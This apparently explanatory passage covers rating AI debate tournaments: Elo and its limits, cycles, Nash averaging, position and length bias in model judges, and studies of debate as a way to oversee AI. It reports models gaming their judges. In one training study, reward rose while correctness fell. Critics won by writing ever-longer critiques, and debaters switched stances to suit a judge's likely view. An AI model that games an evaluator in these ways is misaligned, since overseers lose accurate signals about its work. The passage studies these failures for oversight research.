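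The evidence against the model was weakest for Chatbot Arena, with a p-value of 0.001. The standard version of the test had detected no departure from the model, so Tang, Wang and Jin used a version that can detect cycles. With nearly 1.5 million votes, a test can detect departures too small to matter in practice.

Forecast accuracy gives a better idea of the size of the problem. Tang, Wang and Jin compared Elo with a system that gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles, and with one that uses only each pair's past results. The table shows the average loss per match for four of the records. Lower is better, and always forecasting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693.

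| Record | Elo | Several numbers per player | Each pair's own results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Tennis | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| StarCraft | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Hearthstone | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Elo beat the richer system on five of the eight records, although its model was false for all of them. A richer system has more to estimate, and with too few matches its estimation errors outweigh the errors from Elo's simplifications. In the experiments, this typically happened below about 1,000 matches per player. The card game Hearthstone, with 62,453 matches among only 27 kinds of deck, is well above that level. Chatbot Arena is too, but the richer system gained nothing there because single ratings already described the votes almost as well as it could.

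The same trade-off favours Elo in small debate tournaments. Suppose $N$ agents of similar strength play $m$ independent matches per pair. A pair's own results estimate its log-odds with a variance of about $4/m$. A batch fit also draws on both agents' matches against everyone else, which reduces the variance to about $8/(Nm)$. The fit therefore gives the better forecast for a pair, on average, unless its systematic error for that pair exceeds

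$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{m}\left(1-\frac{2}{N}\right)}$$

With seven agents and 20 matches per pair, this comes to 66 Elo points, or about 9 percentage points in the forecast for an even pair. With 200 matches per pair, it falls to 21 Elo points. A 32-point error like the one in the Llama example would be worth accepting with 20 matches per pair, but not with 200.

Rankings can hold even when forecasts for related models are wrong. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the Arena ratings for near-copies, ratings changed by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.9999, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, which kept the ratings stable. A debate tournament made up mostly of related models wouldn't have that protection.

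### Ratings with more than one number

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes multidimensional Elo for results that contain cycles. In its simplest form, each agent has a rating $r$ and two further numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\ln \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = r_i - r_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

We can picture each agent's $a$ and $b$ as the coordinates of an arrow. If two agents' arrows point in the same direction, the last two terms cancel and only the ratings matter. Three agents with equal ratings and equally long arrows, each a third of a turn from the next, form a perfect cycle.

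The paper applies this to eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these pairings. Multidimensional Elo predicted the right one in all three, with forecast win rates of 72%, 98% and 55%. The closer fit is unsurprising, though, because multidimensional Elo used three numbers per program to fit only 28 pairs.

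Bertrand and colleagues use two numbers per agent for results that are transitive but not additive:

$$\ln \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = v_i v_j\,(u_i - u_j)$$

Here $u$ is an agent's strength and $v$ is its consistency, which is positive when the results are transitive. Consistent agents have more lopsided results against both weaker and stronger opponents. In the trio where A narrowly beats B and C while B beats C by a wide margin, this system can reproduce all three win rates by giving A the highest strength and a very low consistency.

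Bertrand and colleagues used results from a range of games to test forecasts for pairs they had left out of the fit. On average, their system beat both Elo and multidimensional Elo, and the gain over Elo was largest in games known for cycles. It did worse in games with random results, where the extra numbers fitted noise. In online chess, the main pattern among strong players became fully transitive once the data included only pairs with more than 80 games. StarCraft remained less transitive even among pairs with more than 200 games.

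Nash averaging, also from *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, keeps one score per agent but changes how much each opponent counts toward it. The method is based on a game in which two players each choose an agent, or a random mix of agents, and each player's payoff is the log-odds that their agent wins. There is always at least one mix that no other choice can beat on average. Nash averaging finds the most even of these mixes and scores each agent by its average log-odds of winning against that mix.

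In the cycle with win rates of 99%, the mix gives each agent a third, and all three score zero. When a copy of C joins, the two copies share C's third and every agent still scores zero, so the copy no longer lifts B above A. If the results are additive, the mix contains only the strongest agent, and each agent's score is its log-odds of beating that agent.

But Nash averages can jump when the results barely change. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and C beats A 50.1% of the time. All three agents in this cycle score zero. If C's win rate against A drops to 49.9%, the equilibrium mix contains only A, and B falls about 260 Elo points behind. A debate tournament of ordinary size can't distinguish 50.1% from 49.9%, so an organiser should use Nash averaging only as a secondary check, mainly for whether copies have distorted the ratings. *Self-evolving expertise in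 complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) similarly supplements its agents' online Elo ratings with a Bradley–Terry model that includes draws and with AlphaRank, a game-theoretic ranking method that allows for cycles.

### Checking a debate tournament

To check whether one rating per agent is enough, an organiser can start by using the match log to tabulate wins and matches for every pair, with a separate count for each side of the debate. Every pair has to meet, because a cycle can't show up if one of its pairings is missing, as in Boubdir and colleagues' test.

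The organiser compares each pair's actual wins with the number the fitted ratings predict. For a pair with $n$ matches and expected score $E$, the difference divided by $\sqrt{nE(1-E)}$ should usually lie between −2 and 2. The sum of the squares of these values over all pairs tests the whole model, with $(N-1)(N-2)/2$ degrees of freedom for $N$ agents. For seven agents, that is 15, and a total above 25 is significant at the 5% level. If pairs debate the same topic repeatedly, the threshold has to rise with the design effect.

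Passing this test in a small tournament is only weak evidence that additivity holds. In the trio with win rates of 60%, 60% and 65%, an organiser would need about 2,700 independent matches per pair to have an 80% chance of detecting that additivity fails. If A beats C only 55% of the time rather than 65%, about 260 matches per pair are enough.

Leaving out pairs tests the ratings the way people use them, to predict matches that haven't happened. The organiser removes every match between two agents, refits the ratings, forecasts the removed results, and repeats this for each pair. Removing random matches is too lenient a test, because the pair's remaining matches still affect the forecast.

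Bakshi and colleagues ran a similar check without fitting ratings. They compared each pair's direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by shared opponents. If additivity holds, a line through these points has a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models and 1.28 for versions of one model. A debate organiser can draw the same plot, with separate lines for related and unrelated agents.

Some cycles appear by chance even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Among seven agents spaced 50 points apart, with 21 independent debates per pair, about one of the 35 trios will form a cycle on average. With 201 debates per pair, cycles will almost never appear. If every verdict were a coin toss, an average of nearly nine trios would form cycles, however many debates each pair had.

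*Game Arena* (2026), which ranks eight models by their games against each other, found the same dependence on sample size. Its full record contains no cycles. Random resamples as large as the full record averaged 0.047 cycles, while samples of 1,000 games, or about 36 per pair, averaged 2.05.

The organiser can check whether cycles are due to chance by simulating the tournament many times from the fitted ratings, with the same schedule, and counting the cycles in each simulation. If the real tournament has no more cycles than a typical simulation, the cycles are no reason to abandon single ratings. If it has far more, the organiser should rerun the debates between the agents in those cycles on new topics. If a cycle among the top agents appears again, those agents should share first place, with their head-to-head records printed beside the ratings.

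## What the judge puts into the rating

The ratings from a debate tournament depend on who judged the matches, even when there are plenty of matches, varied topics and no cycles. A judge's opinion decides each debate, since debate has no equivalent of checkmate. Readers of the ratings usually want to know something else, such as which agent argues truthfully or which hypothesis is right.

The argument that a debate rating measures success before a particular judge has four steps.

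1. Apart from who played whom, the only thing about a match that enters Elo's formula or a batch fit is the score, and the score comes from the judge's verdict.
2. The fitted strength therefore describes how easily an agent wins that judge's verdicts.
3. True or well-supported arguments raise the rating only if they make a favourable verdict more likely.
4. The match log doesn't show whether they do. Finding out takes outside information, such as the correct answers.

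The first two steps follow from the arithmetic, so the dispute is about how often judges side with the truthful debater. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI, expected lying convincingly to be harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, skilled debaters expose each other's errors, and a high rating for persuasiveness is also some evidence of truthfulness.

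The ordinary rating wouldn't measure truthfulness even if the judge were perfect. Suppose each agent defends the correct answer in half its debates and a wrong answer in the rest, and the judge always picks the correct one. Every agent then wins half its debates, and all the ratings are equal. Ratings differ only when some agents win while defending a wrong answer or lose while defending the correct one. To learn about truth from the tournament, we have to rate each agent separately on the two sides.

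### Khan and colleagues' early evidence

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) fitted separate ratings of this kind. Their questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, which the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one, over three rounds with at most 150 words per argument. A tool marked the quotations that matched the story word for word, and the judge had instructions to trust only those.

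Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four base models. Some wrote up to 32 drafts of each argument and kept the one that another model found most persuasive, while others revised their drafts after criticism. The debaters played four rounds of a Swiss tournament, or 40 pairings. Each pairing debated 291 questions twice, swapping answers the second time, and GPT-4-Turbo judged every transcript in both orders. The researchers then fitted all the ratings at once by minimising the squared error between predicted and actual win rates, with plain Claude 2.1's rating fixed at zero.

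For the second fit, they gave each debater a rating $E^C$ for defending correct answers and a rating $E^I$ for defending incorrect ones. When debater 1 has the correct answer, its expected score against debater 2 is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E^I_2 - E^C_1)/400}}$$

If the two debaters are copies of one model, this is also the judge's expected accuracy, and it depends only on the correct-side advantage, $E^C - E^I$. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points, and 88% to about 346.

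Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately when the debaters had higher ratings. With the most persuasive debaters, model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In this experiment, an organiser could have picked the debaters that helped the judge most by rating alone, without knowing any answers.

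The link between persuasion and truth depended on the set-up. In consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer without an opponent, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. Accuracy also fell when debaters could only argue, without verified quotations. The models' training for honesty may also have strengthened this link, since they sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The base model was the strongest predictor of a debater's rating, so the 20 debaters are closer to four independent cases.

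GPT-4-Turbo also favored longer arguments. The debaters' ratings rose when Khan and colleagues raised the target from 100 words per argument to 200 and then 300, so the researchers imposed the strict word limit.

### The same debaters before other judges

Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the tournament's debates again. Each judge produced different ratings, and some debaters changed rank. The stronger judges produced a wider range of ratings.

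Human judges departed further from the model judges' ratings. Across the model judges, the GPT-4-Turbo debater that chose among 16 drafts had a rating of 141, a Claude 2.1 debater had 79, and a GPT-3.5 debater had −60. Claude's 139-point lead over GPT-3.5 gives it an expected score of 0.69 in that matchup. But over 519 human judgements, Claude and GPT-3.5 produced very similar results, and both were much less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, which the model judges had rated only 62 points above Claude.

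This comparison is indirect. Khan and colleagues inferred persuasiveness from how often people chose correctly after reading each model's consultancies and its debates against itself, not from human-judged matches between the three models. The two weaker models also had a different set of 32 questions. The results therefore don't provide human Elo ratings, but they suggest that a rating gap measured with model judges poorly predicts what people will find persuasive.

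### Nine tasks instead of one

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether these findings hold beyond reading comprehension. Their nine tasks included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. They rated five debaters on single opening arguments, using 512 sampled pairings judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

All five debaters had higher ratings when arguing the correct side, so that part of the earlier result held up. It was much less clear that this advantage grew with overall rating. It increased slightly on reading tasks, where the judge couldn't see the source text, and showed no clear trend on closed questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Judge accuracy also rose with debater rating on reading tasks but varied little on closed questions, since a judge needs the debaters less when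 it can work out the answer itself.

One of the five debaters was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that chose the most persuasive of four drafts. This raised its rating, but in a separate test, choosing among four drafts didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. A higher rating can therefore reflect more persuasive arguments that don't help the judge reach the right answer.

Kenton and colleagues also noticed that both of their Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its general ability would suggest. They speculate that the judges prefer text from their own model family, but Khan and colleagues had found no clear sign of such a preference.

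### Later evidence

Research from 2025 and 2026 helps explain when persuasive arguments are also correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on coding problems and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate raised the judge's classification score by 7 to 16 points over hearing the proposer alone, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong solutions. The other two pairings showed no benefit.

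Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a benefit, the judge mostly treated the criticism as testimony and summarised it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But if the pattern holds, being correct could help a critic win with one judge but not with another.

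The judge's prior beliefs also matter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Results for model judges varied widely.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
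|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were all statistically significant except the drop for Claude Sonnet 4, which narrowly missed. The team also gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true or a false general belief about each topic before the debate. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones, so debate did little to correct the false beliefs. In a tournament with such a judge, winning would depend mostly on which side an agent drew. This fits the team's 2025 experiment on moral questions, in which the judge mostly favoured the same stance no matter which debater defended it.

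Agents may also adapt to the judge. In that 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues let debaters choose a stance after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with their belief. The models often switched to the stance the judge was likely to prefer, but rarely switched without the description. An organiser who lets agents choose their side may therefore be rating their ability to guess the judge's opinion.

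In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of a model gaining a judge's approval while becoming less accurate. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with a reward based on how many of eight verdicts from a weaker, fixed judge accepted its solution. The reward kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. If that judge had also decided matches in a tournament, later versions of the model would probably have ranked above earlier ones that solved more problems.

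Adding a critic that earned points when the judge rejected a solution kept the judge accurate for much longer. It also raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. This fits the 2024 experiments, which suggested that an opponent can make persuasion depend more on truth. But the critic helped only with word limits. In early runs without them, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length.

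### Position bias that survives swapping

A judge's preference for whichever side comes first or second is one of the best-studied of these weaknesses. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on Covid and climate claims depended on whether the correct debater spoke first. Averaging the verdicts from both orders keeps this bias from favoring either agent, but it still shrinks the gaps between agents, as the earlier example with speaking order showed. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out how much the gaps shrink.

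Suppose a judge reads two equally good answers and picks the first with probability $p$. Its position preference is the difference between its chances of picking the first and the second:

$$D = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time has $D = 0.8$. Now let one answer be better by a small amount $x$, and let $\gamma$ be the judge's sensitivity, meaning how much its log-odds change per unit of quality. In either order, the better answer's chance of winning rises by about $\gamma x\,p(1-p)$, so the average over both orders is

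$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma x\,p(1-p)$$

Near one half, a change in probability corresponds to four times as large a change in log-odds. The averaged verdicts therefore have log-odds of about

$$4p(1-p)\,\gamma x = (1 - D^2)\,\gamma x$$

With $D = 0.8$, the factor is $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$, so only 36% of the true sensitivity remains. When most verdicts depend on position, a small difference in quality can change only a few of them.

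| Picks the first of two equal answers | D | Sensitivity left after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 96% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4% |

The judge with $D = 0.8$ turns a true gap of 100 Elo points into one of about 37. The formula applies only when the agents are nearly equal in strength. Larger gaps shrink by a smaller proportion, and a true gap of 400 points becomes about 198.

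Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 15 model judges. The measured losses of sensitivity matched it closely, with a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. With both answer orders averaged, the median judge kept 93% of its sensitivity, but Llama 4 Scout kept only 54%. The most extreme judge in the collection picked the first answer more than 99% of the time.

With one judge and a balanced schedule, this shrinkage compresses the ratings without changing the ranking. The ranking can change when several judges with different biases decide different matches, or when some agents appear first more often than others. The paper's method, OSCAR, accounts for this by estimating each judge's sensitivity together with its preferences for position, length and its own model family. It needs a record of which answer the judge saw first.

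On MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chat models, a fit without position effects ranked claude-v1 first among six models. OSCAR swapped the top two, putting GPT-4 first and leaving the other four in place. Its full order matched a ranking from 1,689 human votes.

Leaving out such biases also makes the error bars unreliable. In simulations with known strengths, OSCAR's 95% intervals, which allow for correlation within prompts, contained the true win probability 94.4% to 95.2% of the time. Intervals from a fit that allowed for the same correlation but left out the bias effects contained it only 55.3% of the time with 1,000 judgements. With 10,000, that fell to 36.3% because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

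### The critique of judged tournaments

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) apply this concern to tournaments of scientific ideas, arguing that an Elo tournament "amplifies whatever the underlying judge rewards". Debate scores, simulated reviews and tournament rankings all come from one model grading another. More comparisons rank the ideas more precisely by the judge's preferences but add no new kind of evidence. If the judge favors polished proposals, the tournament will rank them at the top with high confidence, and a flawed one can take up a whole experiment before anyone notices the flaw.

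In a simple model, 100 hypotheses differ in scientific quality and in superficial appeal, and the two traits are unrelated. If the judge weights both traits equally, the top-ranked hypothesis will be about 1.8 standard deviations above average in each. If the judge considered only quality, the top hypothesis would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in quality. A system that builds new hypotheses from the winners, as Google's Co-Scientist does, can increase both traits in every generation.

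In the same model, the winner is still much better than average, so a tournament with an imperfect judge can be useful for choosing what to test. The danger is greatest when appeal is easier to improve than quality, because a rising rating may then reflect mostly appeal. Ding and colleagues make a structural argument and don't measure how far any tournament's ratings have drifted from quality.

### What other judges, known answers and experts can repair

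Adding judges helps when their mistakes differ. Khan and colleagues gained 4 percentage points of accuracy by taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo, but more verdicts did not raise accuracy further. Combining the verdicts of up to six human judges raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, depending on the voting method.

The panels in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study did less well. Increasing the number of model judges from three to seven made no significant difference. Discussion among seven judges from a mix of models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion, a change that could be due to chance. Even for people, most of the improvement came from reading the debate rather than from combining votes. After reading it, individuals were right about 61% of the time, compared with 62.5%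 for a majority vote and 65.3% for a vote weighted by confidence.

Choosing the most capable models for a panel doesn't guarantee good judges. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters agreed with human ratings of debate speeches better than GPT-4o did. Strong judges also gave lower scores than people, but this matters less in a tournament, because lowering both sides' scores equally doesn't change the difference between them.

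Liu and colleagues prove that if every judge and every agent comes from one of two model families, the verdicts can't show whether one family is better or the judges favour their own. Adding a judge from a third family solves this problem. Even then, a preference that all the judges share, such as a preference for length, can't be detected unless the organiser measures that feature separately.

Questions with known answers can expose such shared errors. An organiser can include some in the tournament, fit separate ratings for each agent when it argues the correct side and the incorrect side, and check whether highly rated agents gain more from arguing the correct side. This takes a fair number of questions. If a judge is right in 70 of 100 independent debates between copies of one agent, the estimated advantage of the correct side is 147 Elo points, but the 95% interval runs from about 78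 to 230.

Such a test gives little evidence about other kinds of questions. The advantage behaved differently on reading tasks and closed questions, and moral questions have no agreed answers to test against. For scientific hypotheses, Ding and colleagues discuss benchmarks in which a system must rediscover a published finding, and tools that run statistical tests on a hypothesis. Neither can check a new idea whose decisive experiment nobody can yet run, because rediscovery requires an existing finding and a statistical test requires data that someone has or can collect now.

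Once laboratory experiments become possible, they can check such an idea, and their results don't depend on how persuasive the idea sounded. But experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers usually test only the top-ranked ideas. This leaves little evidence about how lower-ranked ideas would have performed, as with Co-Scientist's laboratory results.

Expert reviewers are cheaper, but they can make mistakes too. Khan and colleagues' human judges, who were trained readers rather than subject experts, chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, most often because the correct side presented its evidence poorly. Experts also partly disagreed with the tournament's results for Co-Scientist's hypotheses. Ding and colleagues regard tools that involve a scientist in editing the ideas as only a partial response.

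Experts are most informative when they review a random sample of matches from the whole range of ratings, without seeing the judge's verdicts. With 100 such matches, an organiser can estimate how often the experts agree with the judge to within about 10 percentage points. The disagreements may also show which agents benefit from the judge's preferences. If the judge chose the longer speech in most of the disputed matches, for example, the organiser could set a word limit and rerun the tournament.
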